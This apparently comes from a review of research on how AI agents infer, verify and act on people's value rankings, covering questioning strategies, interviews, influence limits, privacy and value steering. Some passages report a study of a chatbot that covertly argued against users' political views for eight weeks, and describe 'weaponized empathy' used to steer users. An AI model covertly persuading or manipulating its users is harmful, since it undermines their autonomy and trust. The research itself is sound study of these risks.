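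In each round, the classifier labels all the justifications that nobody has checked yet. For each of their writers, a program computes one ranking from choices (method C) and one from justifications (method M). It then measures how far apart the rankings are with the Kemeny distance:

d = ½ Σⱼ Σₖ |xⱼₖ − yⱼₖ|.

Here xⱼₖ is 1 if the ranking from choices puts value j above value k, −1 if it puts j below k, and 0 if they tie. The numbers yⱼₖ describe the ranking from justifications in the same way. The formula halves the sum because it counts each pair of values twice. A pair adds 2 to the distance if the two rankings put it in opposite orders, 1 if only one ranking ties the two values, and 0 if the rankings agree. Five values form ten pairs, so the largest possible distance is 20.

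The earlier resident's points ranked cost-effectiveness (v1) first, followed by cooperation (v4), landscape (v2), leadership (v3) and self-determination (v5), but the resident's only justification put leadership first and left the other four values tied.

| Pairs of values | Ranking from choices | Ranking from the justification | Added to the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership with cost-effectiveness, cooperation and landscape (3 pairs) | Leadership lower | Leadership higher | 3 × 2 = 6 |
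| Leadership with self-determination (1 pair) | Leadership higher | Leadership higher | 0 |
| The other four values with one another (6 pairs) | In order | Tied | 6 × 1 = 6 |

The distance is 12 out of 20, and half of it comes from values that the resident never mentioned.

Suppose a second resident with the same points writes much more, and the justifications rank leadership first but keep the other four values in the same order as the choices. This resident contradicts their choices as much as the first one does, but the distance is only 6. A third resident with the same points mentions only cost-effectiveness, which the choices also rank first. The distance is again 6, all of it from ties, even though the justification doesn't contradict the choices.

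The measure therefore treats silence as partial disagreement, so the strategy tends to select people who wrote little. In every round of Liscio and colleagues' experiment, the selected participants had written fewer justifications than average. The agent knows least about these people, and it would be more useful to ask them for another reason than to ask whether it had read their justifications correctly. Someone who wrote one sentence can only correct the agent's reading of that sentence. To find real contradictions, the program could count only the pairs that both rankings put in a strict order. The three residents would then score 6, 6 and 0.

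### What the test of the strategy found

Liscio and colleagues simulated the questioning using data from the completed energy survey. Whenever the strategy selected a participant, the program looked up the labels that human annotators had already given that person's justifications and treated them as the participant's answers. The classifier started with labels for 10% of the participants who had written any justifications, and received labels for 39 more in each of five rounds. The researchers repeated the procedure on ten different splits of the data.

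Liscio and colleagues compared the strategy with choosing participants at random and with uncertainty sampling, which selects the justifications whose labels the classifier is least sure about. They found no significant difference. With about 30% of the justifications labelled, all three brought the classifier close to a micro F1 of 0.64, the score of a model trained on all the available labels. The estimated rankings also improved at much the same rate. With about 15% labelled, uncertainty sampling gave slightly worse rankings than the other two, but they rightly draw no firm conclusion from such a small gap.

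Liscio and colleagues offer two explanations for the null result. First, the accuracy of the rankings depends mostly on the accuracy of the labels, so anything that improves the classifier also improves the rankings. Second, a large distance may reveal little about a participant in this survey, because large distances were common. The average was 8.0 even with the labels that people had assigned. The second explanation fits the worked example, in which ties alone produced a distance of 6. Liscio and colleagues suggest other ways to select people, such as choosing those with the most ties or those whose points differ most from the average. They also warn that people with very large disagreements may be outliers, whose answers would be an unrepresentative sample for training the classifier.

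The result is evidence against this way of choosing whom to ask, but it is much weaker evidence on whether asking helps. A real participant could add a reason, change the points or explain that the list lacks a value they care about, and stored labels contain none of this.

### Finding the most informative question

A personal agent has only one user, so it only has to choose which questions to ask. Suppose the grocery agent thinks its household is equally likely to put animal welfare or price first. The table compares three yes-or-no questions, with made-up chances of a yes.

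| Question | Chance of yes if animal welfare comes first | Chance of yes if price comes first | Uncertainty about the answer (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown eggs instead of white, at the same price? | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Free-range eggs on a weekday, for €1 more? | 80% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Free-range meat for guests, for €1 more? | 95% | 85% | 0.47 | 0.02 |

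The uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer with probability p of a yes is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 bit for even odds and 0 for certainty. The expected information gain is this uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the agent already knew which value came first. For the weekday eggs, the agent expects a yes half the time, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. If it knew the household's ranking, it would still be unsure of the answer by H(0.8) = 0.72 bits. The difference is 0.28.

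Uncertainty sampling would rate the first two questions equally, because the agent can't predict the answer to either. But the colour of the eggs has nothing to do with how the person ranks their values, while a yes to the weekday question raises the probability that animal welfare comes first from 50% to 80%.

VISTA, the system by Xu and colleagues that infers a hidden profile from a few survey answers, selects its questions in a similar way. It describes each person with 32 numbers and keeps a probability distribution for each, with a best estimate and a spread, which it updates after every answer. To choose the next question, it draws 64 possible versions of the person from these distributions and predicts how each would answer. It then picks the question whose answer should be most informative about the person's answers to other questions. Xu and colleagues chose this goal over estimating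 the 32 numbers as precisely as possible, because a precise estimate doesn't help if the number affects none of the answers the system has to predict.

Xu and colleagues tested VISTA on 848 people from the United States and the United Kingdom who had taken part in the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey of attitudes. For each person, the system could ask about any of 131 items and then predicted eight other answers. Asking one question gave 43.5% of the accuracy gain that the system would get from the person's full set of answers, and asking two gave 70.1%.

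They compared it with standard adaptive testing, used in computerised exams, which places each person on a single scale and picks the question that best locates them on it. The standard method did much worse on the World Values Survey, and its accuracy barely improved as it asked more questions. One scale may be enough for an exam, where people differ mainly in how much they know, but someone's views on religion, immigration and trust in science do not all follow from one number.

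VISTA relies on patterns learned from thousands of other people. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) applies the same idea to preferences about a chatbot's answers, such as how much detail to give. Its system, CAPE, first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their preferences. CAPE was tested with simulated users, who typically cared about only two to four of the 15 criteria it could ask about. Its answers matched their preferences at a rate of 80.8%, compared with 68.5% for a model that had learned to ask questions by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). CAPE had about 12,000 adjustable numbers, compared with 8 billion in the other model.

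Most of CAPE's advantage came from using correlations between preferences. Choosing each question based on earlier answers saved only about one more question per conversation. For values, Schwartz's circle already supplies some of these correlations. If a user ranks tradition high, the agent can expect conformity to be fairly high and stimulation fairly low before asking about either.

VISTA's results don't carry over directly to value inference as Liscio defines it, because the 32 numbers in a person's profile are not a ranking of named values. Xu and colleagues found that the main direction in which people's profiles changed the model's answers corresponded to religious traditionalism. But a designer would need a further step to work out from a profile whether someone puts freedom above safety. The questions are also fixed survey items with set answers. The program needs many other people's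 answers to an item to judge how informative it is, so it could not write a new question about Saturday's chicken.

### Interviews by language models

Language models can write new questions, but not always good ones. Bose and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues in which leading models tried to find out what users wanted before answering. In 29% of attempts, the final answer suited the user worse than a generic one would have. Researchers have therefore given models a plan to follow, although some also study less structured exchanges. *AI and My Values* (2026), for instance, looks at how well chatbots extract values from casual conversation.

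*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) describes one such plan. GPT-4 interviewed a representative sample of 500 Americans about what a chatbot should consider when it answers a contentious question, such as one from a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. When people started with a slogan, a rule or a goal, as many did, GPT-4 asked about meaningful choices they had made and what they had paid attention to when making them. It kept only the considerations that the person valued for their own sake. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk, but only the second consideration reveals a value.

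The interviewer writes the result on a "values card", with a title and a list of what the person attends to. In the trial, 97% of participants reached the stage of having a card, including people who began with "Abortion is murder". Participants said the process had made it clearer to them what was important to them.

The cards are more specific than most lists of values. Honesty, for example, can become one card about matching one's claims to the evidence and another about speaking carefully so that others don't misunderstand. But a card describes a single value in a single context and does not rank it against others. Klingefjord and colleagues did ask participants to compare cards by which value was wiser, but a person can consider a value wiser than the one they usually act on.

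The largest test of interviewing is in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society, improvising follow-up questions. The researchers then gave Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person and had it predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

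| Information given to the model | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographics, such as age, gender and race | 60.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview transcript | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| *For comparison: the person's own answers two weeks later* | *79.5%* |

The interview did clearly better than always guessing the most common answer, which would have been right 59.3% of the time, but no better than a set of survey answers. The interview was more useful for questions about work, religion and well-being, and the survey for questions about attitudes, so the two partly complemented each other.

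Neither the interview nor the survey answers helped predict what people did with real money. In five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to give a stranger, the model's average error on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers added. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how those values affect behaviour when incentives are involved. This is a strong reason for a shopping agent to use conversation to supplement the purchase record rather than replace it.

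### When to stop asking

VISTA stops when the best remaining question is expected to yield less than a set fraction of the information expected from the best question at the start. In the grocery example, the weekday question had an expected yield of 0.28 bits, so if the fraction were a tenth, the threshold would be 0.028 bits. If the person said yes to the weekday eggs, the question about meat for guests would have an expected yield of only about 0.015 bits, so the agent would not ask it.

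On the World Values Survey, this rule stopped VISTA after an average of 8.1 of the 131 questions, or 6%, and kept 94% of the gain from the full set of answers. Continuing to ten questions made no significant difference. Adaptive testing stops when its estimate of a person's position on the scale is precise enough. With the usual threshold, it stopped after 6.7 questions and kept 31% of the gain. The best threshold that Xu and colleagues tried kept 42%. VISTA was 1.65 percentage points more accurate than that best version, which suggests that even the full set of answers added only about three points of accuracy.

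The advantage was smaller on the other two datasets. On PrimeX, a survey of Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world, VISTA stopped after a quarter of the questions with 62.5% of the gain. Adaptive testing never became precise enough to stop and used nearly all of the ten questions it was allowed, but its final result was not significantly different from VISTA's. On simulated food preferences, adaptive testing stopped sooner, after 10 of 20 questions against VISTA's 14.7, and each achieved about 95% of the gain it would have had from all 20.

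An agent that stops only when it reaches a fixed level of precision may never get there with the questions available, and will then keep asking to no purpose. A relative rule avoids this by stopping the agent once the remaining questions are worth little compared with the first. But if all the questions were poor from the start, the agent can stop while it still knows very little.

Open interviews also give diminishing returns. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so the remaining fifth preserved about three quarters of the improvement over demographics. But that fifth came from all parts of the interview. An agent that stopped a fifth of the way through, after 24 minutes, might do worse because it would miss whole topics.

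Liscio and colleagues regard when to stop as an open research problem. They compare the stopping point to saturation in qualitative research, when further interviews add nothing new, and would also consider how much effort people have put in and whether they accept the results. For one person, a simple version would be to stop after several answers in a row leave the ranking unchanged, provided those questions could have changed it.

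None of these rules depends on what the agent is about to do with the estimate. Suppose the agent is 80% sure that the household puts animal welfare first, and buying the wrong eggs would cost the household the equivalent of €1. Even a perfectly reliable answer would save only 0.2 × €1 = €0.20 on average, which probably isn't worth the interruption. If the agent is about to sign up for a year of meat deliveries and the wrong choice would cost €100, the same answer is worth up to €20, so the agent should ask.

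## Checking the estimate with the person and correcting it

When an agent stops asking questions, it has a ranking of the person's values but doesn't know whether the ranking is right. Liscio and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks that the process worked as its designers intended, from validation, which checks that the result satisfies its users. An estimate can pass both checks and still be false. For example, a household may be pleased to hear that it puts animal welfare first, even if it never buys free-range meat. To test for accuracy, the agent needs something to compare the estimate with.

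### What could count as a correct answer

Researchers often check the estimate against the person's scores on a questionnaire such as Schwartz's. The scores are easy to collect and come from the person, but they describe what matters to them in general. An agent would fail this test if it had correctly found that a household puts animal welfare first only when there are guests. People also misread items or react to their wording. One participant in *AI and My Values* struggled with an item about wanting a "secure and stable" country because she wondered whether agreeing would make her sound like a Republican.

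An outside judge can read all the evidence and has no reason to flatter anyone. But the evaluators in the energy survey agreed with each other on only 45% of comparisons, and a judge sees only what the person wrote down.

The person's judgment of the estimate deserves special weight, because the agent acts on their behalf and they know things that nobody else does. But they may approve a wrong estimate because it flatters them, because the agent explained it persuasively, or because they want to get on with a task such as shopping.

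Predicting later choices is a stricter test, because the agent can record its prediction beforehand and cannot explain away a miss. But the agent can predict correctly without understanding the household's values, for example when the household buys the same milk every week. If the agent fills the basket itself, it is also partly predicting its own behaviour. If the household accepts nine out of ten suggestions regardless of what they are, the agent will be right 90% of the time whatever ranking it uses.

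Predictions are most informative when two rankings disagree about what the person will choose and the agent has not influenced the choice. Suppose the agent's old and new rankings give opposite predictions for ten such choices, and the new one predicts eight correctly. If the two rankings were equally good, the new one would get eight or more right only about 5% of the time.

I would let the person's considered verdict decide what the agent may do, and use predictions to decide how confident it should be.

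### Comparing a month of chat with a questionnaire

*AI and My Values* compared estimates from casual conversation with people's views of themselves. The researchers recruited 20 people, aged 23 on average, through their networks. In 2025, the participants chatted with a bot called Day for about a month. Day was instructed to behave like a curious friend, and the instructions did not mention values. On average, participants sent 159 messages and chatted for 3.3 hours.

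Participants also completed the 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. A language model then answered the same items on each person's behalf, using only their chats, and gave a reason for every answer. Participants examined the results in interviews of up to two hours.

The model's scores correlated with the self-reported ones at about 0.58. On average, it gave the same answer as the participant 30% of the time and came within one point, on a six-point scale, 64% of the time. Both results are less impressive than they seem because most people rate kindness above power, so a program that gave everyone the same typical profile would also get a positive correlation and often come within one point.

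Weighted kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement and counts large misses more heavily than small ones. It averaged only 0.25 across the 19 values.

| Value | Answers within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 59% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79% | 0.41 |
| Tradition | 54% | 0.15 |
| Power over resources | 49% | 0.11 |
| Security of society | 54% | 0.08 |
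| Face (protecting one's public image) | 51% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 75% | 0.01 |

For self-direction of thought, the model's estimates were usually close but barely differentiated between participants. This may be partly due to the questionnaire, since participants' answers to its three items on this value were barely consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.18, where 1 is perfect).

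The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. The researchers suspect that this bias came from its training data. Another possible cause is that young people talking to a bot about work and hobbies rarely mention customs, and the model tended to treat values people didn't mention as unimportant to them.

Errors like these matter more for a ranking than random ones because further conversation may not cancel them out. Suppose a user's true scores are 4.6 for tradition and 4.2 for self-direction. If the model scores tradition 0.4 too low and self-direction 0.3 too high, it gets 4.2 and 4.5, which reverses their order. The researchers recommend regularly calibrating the model for each value against people's own reports. A designer could subtract each value's average error from its score, but this works only if the model makes roughly the same error for everyone.

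### What participants accepted and rejected

Participants liked specific details and connections between different parts of their lives. In one test, a model wrote answers in their name, and they rated each answer without knowing how the model had produced it. On questions participants had chosen themselves, answers based on their chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 for "like me", compared with 4.62 for answers based only on their questionnaire scores, 3.70 for answers based on random values, and 2.27 for an imitation of the participant's opposite. The ratings reflect both content and tone, so a familiar tone could raise the score of an answer that got the person's values wrong.

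People objected most when the model misjudged how strongly they held a value or relied on far-fetched evidence. It rated one man's interest in wealth at 2, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab, while he rated it at 5. It gave a woman a 6 for wanting never to be shamed, with a stated confidence of 95%, because she had described herself as embarrassed to exist, which it mistook for concern about her public image. She had given herself a 3 and said she didn't much care what others thought of her.

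In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants thought the chart from their questionnaire represented them better than the chart the model made from their chats. The five who preferred the model's chart included a woman who realised she had misread some questionnaire items, and another who said that Koreans tend to choose answers in the middle. The charts can therefore disagree because of how people answer the questionnaire, as well as because of the model's errors.

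### Why conviction is weak evidence

By the end of the study, 13 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Only five had preferred the model's chart, so at least eight of the 13 were convinced even though they thought a questionnaire had described them better. The question was also about AI in general, not about the accuracy of their own profile.

The explanations could be persuasive. One man had rated the security of his country at 5, but the model gave him a 2 because the subject had never come up in a month of chat. After reading this, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Not mentioning national security for a month is poor evidence that someone doesn't value it, yet the explanation was enough to make him doubt his own answer. The researchers treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and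 they state that they measured perceived alignment, not actual alignment.

People also tend to recognise themselves in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Some participants gave the random answers middling scores because those answers were pleasant and general. A better test would show each person five unlabelled profiles, their own and four from other participants, and ask them to find theirs. About four of 20 people would pick correctly by guessing, so 13 correct picks would be much better evidence than 13 people saying they were convinced.

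### Finding the fault in Amber's estimate

In Liscio's example, an imaginary citizen named Amber takes part in an online discussion of COVID-19 rules, where citizens comment and vote on proposals, and her agent infers how she ranks her values. If the ranking looks wrong, the agent has to return to identification if the list of values has a gap, to classification if it misread her words, or to estimation if it put the values in the wrong order.

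In the 2023 version by Liscio and colleagues, the agent investigates when Amber's ranking differs noticeably from society's. This is a poor trigger because the agent checks people with unusual values more than others and misses anyone it has wrongly classed as typical. In the thesis, Liscio has the agent check every participant's estimate.

A short test could tell the faults apart, though Liscio doesn't specify one. Suppose the list contains freedom, safety and economic prosperity. Amber has supported reopening nursing homes to visitors and written, "My father has been alone for six weeks." The classifier labelled this as freedom, and the agent ranks freedom first. Amber says that's wrong.

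The agent should show her the sentence without its label and ask what she meant. After she answers, it should show her the list, with "none of these" as an option, and ask which value fits. Finally, it should ask which value she would put first.

| Amber's answer | Fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| "I meant that families belong together. None of these fits." | Missing value | Add the value and relabel her comments |
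| "I meant safety. He stops eating when he's alone." | Misread words | Correct the label and estimate the ranking again |
| "Yes, I meant freedom, but safety still comes first for me." | Wrong order | Keep the label and revise how the agent estimates the ranking |

Several faults can occur together, so the agent should fix them in this order and recalculate after each fix. Suppose the agent ranks values by how often Amber mentions them, and it has labeled three of her five comments as freedom and two as safety. If she changes two of the freedom labels to safety, the count becomes one to four and safety moves to the top, so misreading her comments was enough to explain the error. If she accepts all five labels but still puts safety first, counting mentions gave the wrong order. The agent should then offer her a new choice in which freedom and safety conflict, to check whether she would act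 on the ranking she states.

Sometimes the agent has too little evidence and needs to ask Amber for more reasons. If she cannot say what she meant, it should continue to consider more than one ranking.

Liscio also proposes letting people adjust their ranking directly. This is quick and gives the person control, but if the agent changes only the ranking, it may make the same mistake with the next comment. The agent should apply Amber's correction immediately and look for what caused the error afterwards. Changes to a shared list or classifier also affect other participants' estimates. Liscio wants the people concerned to take part in such changes, rather than having them made fully automatically.

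### How checking changes the answer

Amber may change her answer because the agent asked her to think about it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that every attempt to elicit preferences also influences them, since people partly construct their preferences as they answer. They conclude that designers should both ask whether an AI system satisfies people's preferences and limit how it influences them.

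One of their proposals is an influence budget. Let θₜ stand for a person's preferences at time t. The shift caused by the agent is the distance d between the preferences expected with the agent and those expected under some baseline, such as minimal intervention:

Δₜ = d(expected θₜ with the agent, expected θₜ under the baseline).

Each shift has to stay below a limit δ, and the sum of all the shifts must not exceed a budget B.

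For example, suppose a household would give animal welfare a weight of 0.40 in each of three months without the agent, but gives it 0.42, 0.45 and 0.46 with the agent's involvement. The shifts are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06, which add up to 0.13. If the limit on each shift, δ, is 0.08 and the budget for their sum, B, is 0.10, no single shift is too large, but the agent exceeds its budget in the third month.

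The proposal turns a vague worry about influence into something measurable, but nobody can observe the same household both with and without the agent. A company could compare randomly chosen groups of users with and without it, but if the agent pushed half its users towards animal welfare and half away from it, the average might not change. The sum also counts a lasting shift again in every period, so a single shift of 0.02 would use up the whole budget in five months. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the limits open. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect harm such as addiction.

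Kanwal and Tran also propose reflective endorsement, a requirement that the person still approve of what happened when they look back on it. This would catch choices that people soon regret, but on its own it is a weak protection against manipulation, because someone whose values the agent has changed may judge the change by their new values and approve. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with the influence budget and other limits, including a rule that the system should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.

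### How far a conversation can move someone

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) give a sense of the size of such effects in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's position on universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

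The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no version of one question, that is about 1 percentage point compared with 21. The covert effect was small partly because 40% of the group never had a conversation in which basic income came up. But even among people who received the argument because of the experiment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark seems to be much less persuasive than a sustained discussion.

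Velez and colleagues measured views on a policy, not value rankings, and chose an issue on which they expected opinions to change easily. They measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so it may have faded later. In a separate test, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot, which presented it favourably to some of them. The favourable presentation's effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

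The study suggests that, for value inference, long conversations about the user's values are a greater concern than an agent's occasional comments. Checking a ranking with the user is one such conversation, although a well-designed agent would not argue for a particular answer. Even neutral discussion can have an effect. Rahman and colleagues found that people's value scores shifted temporarily after they talked through a dilemma with a chatbot.

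Personalisation may also change the evidence that the agent collects next. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people sought advice from language models every day for five days. Those with personalised models sought advice and shared information differently from the others. If a profile affects what people tell the agent, later conversations are not an independent test of that profile.

An agent can reduce these problems by recording the person's answer before showing its own estimate. It should then show the evidence for and against the estimate, including the original sentences, and say how uncertain it is. *AI and My Values* recommends this kind of "friction" so that people examine an explanation instead of absorbing it. This takes time, and a user who only wants to order groceries may skip the evidence and accept the estimate.

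### False reports

So far, I have assumed that people try to answer truthfully, but Liscio and colleagues warn that people may misreport their values or deliberately mislead their agents. Someone with a personal shopping agent gains little by lying, apart from looking better to themselves or to others in the household. In a public consultation, however, someone can influence policy by giving a false ranking of their values.

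How much one false answer can change the result depends on how the organisers combine the answers. Suppose five residents place landscape at positions 1, 1, 2, 2 and 2 in their rankings. A council that wants to minimise the largest gap between its result and any resident's answer would choose the midpoint between the extremes, 1.5. If one resident falsely reports position 5, the midpoint rises to 3. The median would stay at 2, but it gives less weight to a resident who sincerely holds an unusual view.

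Liscio proposes working with economists and social scientists on rules that reward truthful reports, and testing how well the system works with different numbers of dishonest participants. Rewarding truthfulness is difficult because nobody can look up a person's true ranking of values. A scheme that rewards people for agreeing with others could penalise honest people with minority views. An agent can compare what people say with what they buy, but because of the value-action gap, a mismatch does not prove that they lied.

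### Using a profile against the person

An accurate profile can be more dangerous than an inaccurate one because it can be used to manipulate the person. For example, a shop that knows a household cares most about animal welfare can use pictures of happy cows to advertise its most profitable meat. *AI and My Values* uses the term "weaponized empathy" for responses that sound caring but are used to steer people or extract information from them. The researchers propose separating supportive messages from suggestions and letting users see the system's reasoning. But they concede that even participants who could read the reasoning had no way to tell whether it served their interests or a hidden goal.

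We can't rely on users to detect manipulation. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who used the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it as only slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs (0.12 standard deviations). Velez and colleagues suggest independent audits, in which outsiders send a chatbot the same prompts over time and look for politicised changes in its answers. Personal agents are harder to audit this way because they have legitimate reasons to answer different users differently. Auditors could create artificial users who differ only in their values and check whether the agent recommends more expensive products to some of them, but this might miss manipulation that begins only after months of real use.

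Liscio also warns that a repressive government could look for people whose values differ from those it expects and use the results to identify minorities. Liscio suggests that regulations might allow only a person's own agent to store their ranking and let authorities see only combined results. That is a sensible default, but combined results can still reveal an individual's values. If ten residents give safety an average weight of 0.50, and the average is 0.48 after one moves away, the person who left must have given it a weight of 10 × 0.50 − 9 × 0.48 = 0.68. Storing the ranking with the agent also protects the user less if the agent runs on a company's servers.

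### Consent, objection and deletion

Liscio argues that people must consent to value inference. Following the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, Liscio adds that consent should involve more than permission, and that a system could also check whether the action someone agreed to fits their values. This could help when a person agrees to terms they haven't understood. But the check is circular if the agent relies on its own estimate of the person's values, because a wrong ranking could make an unwanted action look acceptable. The agent should therefore get permission even when an action seems to fit the person's values, and ask again when it seems not to.

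In *AI and My Values*, 70% of participants said they were not uneasy about seeing AI analyse their conversations, but 85% were concerned about companies building value profiles. The researchers want inference to be visible, limited and revocable. They also point out that users talk about other people who haven't consented, such as one participant's mother, whose politics she discussed, and another's roommate, whose habits he described. An agent could avoid profiling anyone but its user, but it would still have to process what the user says about others, because "my mother would hate this" may explain the user's choice.

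People also need a way to object after they have consented. Liscio calls for explicit "dissent channels" where they can question the results, but says it is an open problem how to build consent and dissent into software. At a minimum, a user should be able to see which sentences and purchases support a ranking, correct the ranking, and stop the agent from using a particular value. The agent should not demand a justification for every correction, because that would force people to reveal more about themselves to fix a mistake.

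If the ranking is deleted but the chats and receipts remain, the agent can infer much the same ranking again within minutes. Deletion therefore has to include the underlying evidence, or the agent must at least be barred from using that evidence to infer the ranking. Deletion should also cover copies that the agent has sent to shops or other services, which the user may not know about. If the company has used Amber's corrections to train a shared classifier, removing their influence may require retraining it without them. The company should therefore ask for separate permission before it uses anyone's corrections for training.

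## Acting on the estimate for one person and for several

After the user has corrected and accepted an estimate of their values, the agent still has to decide how to act on it. For example, if the agent knows that someone puts animal welfare above price, it has to decide how much more to pay for eggs, and the same fact doesn't help it answer a question about a job offer.

### Selecting the values that matter for a question

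Poole and Jahanbakhsh first select the values that should shape a chatbot's answer, and then steer the chatbot towards them. For each of Schwartz's 19 values, they multiply two numbers:

s = u × r.

Here u is the person's questionnaire score for the value minus their average score, so it is negative for values they care about less than average. A language model rates the value's relevance to the question, r, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program keeps the two values with the highest s. It also picks up to two relevant values with negative scores, so it can tell the chatbot to give them lower priority.

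Suppose a user asks whether to lend their savings to a brother who wants to open a steakhouse. The numbers are made up.

| Value | Person's score (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) | Role in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting nature | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | None |
| Caring for family and friends | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | Prioritise |
| Personal security | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | Prioritise |
| Achievement | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.3 | Give lower priority |

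Nature is this user's top value overall, but it ranks third for this question, so the chatbot's prompt omits it. The two selected values conflict, since caring favours the loan and personal security favours keeping the money. The prompt describes both as things the user strongly values but doesn't state which ranks higher, although the profile contained their order. Adding the order to the prompt would be easy.

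The published formula also gives the wrong result when a question involves only values that the person cares little about. The products for those values are negative, so every irrelevant value, which scores 0, ranks above them. The program should choose only among relevant values with positive scores.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried three ways of steering a model towards selected values. The simplest puts the names and definitions of the values in the prompt. The second, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity. For each value, they ran the model on about 137 pairs of short answers, where one answer expressed the value and the other didn't, and extracted the main difference in activity between them. They then added this difference to the model's activity as it wrote. The third method trains a small adapter for each value, which is a set of extra weights that makes the model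 favour answers expressing that value. The original model stays unchanged. *VISPA* (2026) also combines automatic selection of values with activation steering.

### What steering changed

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested the methods on scenarios in which someone asks for advice about a conflict between two values. Language models wrote and checked 1,501 of these scenarios. From their sample of 959 people, the researchers chose 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each value. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 132 of the scenarios for each profile. A second model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the profile. A third model rated each answer's logic from 1 to 5.

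| Information or steering | Rank correlation with the profile | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Selected values and activation steering | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| Selected values and adapters | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographic information made almost no difference, which is a good reason not to guess a user's values from their age or political party. The stronger methods made the answers somewhat less logical, though the drop was smaller in human ratings (from 4.10 without steering to 3.88 with adapters) than in the model's ratings.

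Selected values also outperformed the full profile with two other models. Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that selecting relevant values matters more than how much the model knows about the user, but most of the advantage seems to come from telling the model to put some values above others. When they removed the part of the prompt about lower-priority values, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295 on a smaller set of answers, about the same as with the full profile. The full-profile prompt labeled some values as low priority but didn't include an instruction to put the others above them. Adding that instruction would make the comparison fairer.

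Power, wealth and achievement were the hardest values to steer the models towards. With adapters and selected values, the correlation was 0.41 for people who put dominance first and 0.61 for those who put nature first. Without steering, the correlation for the dominance group was slightly negative. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the models' tendency towards cautious, prosocial responses interferes with steering. An agent with equally accurate profiles of two users might therefore serve the more ambitious one worse.

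All of these figures measure which values the answers express, not whether users were better served. Readers saw only a small change in expression, rating the selected values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale in answers steered by prompt than in unsteered ones.

In one published example, the answer that better fits the user's profile is worse advice. A user has been offered a funded six-month residency to make a series about street vendors, but organises medicine deliveries for elderly neighbours and helps feed a sister's newborn twins. The user writes that others could take over, but that it would be a scramble and cause some small but real harms. The unsteered model recommended staying. When the prompt included achievement and self-direction, the model leaned towards the residency, which suits this user's profile, but it also told the user that arrangements seemed to be in place for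 the people left behind, which was nearly the opposite of what the user had said. An agent can give the neighbours less weight because its user does, but it shouldn't dismiss the harm to them.

In a better test, researchers would give people advice based either on their own profile or on a stranger's, without telling them which, and ask a month later whether they had followed it and were glad they had. The researchers would need to recruit people who actually face conflicts of values, which are rare in ordinary chatbot use. Poole and Jahanbakhsh examined 10,000 opening requests to a chatbot and found 92 that sought personal advice, only 23 of which contained a clear conflict of values.

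### Ranking actions

*ValuePilot* goes a step further and predicts which action a person would choose. It uses six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. A trained network scores each possible action on each value, from −1 to 1. The person rates the importance of each value from 0 to 1, and the program stretches these ratings with the formula

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))).

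The reasoning is that people tend to give moderate ratings even when they feel strongly. The program then compares the actions two at a time on each value, weights the results by p′ and adds them up.

For example, a person who rates security at 0.8 and curiosity at 0.4 hears a noise in the cellar. After the program adjusts the scores for the situation, locking the door leads by 0.4 on security, and going down to look leads by 1.0 on curiosity. The comparison formula turns these leads into margins of 0.20 and 0.46.

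| Weights | Case for locking the door | Case for going down | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings (0.8 and 0.4) | 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.18 | Go down |
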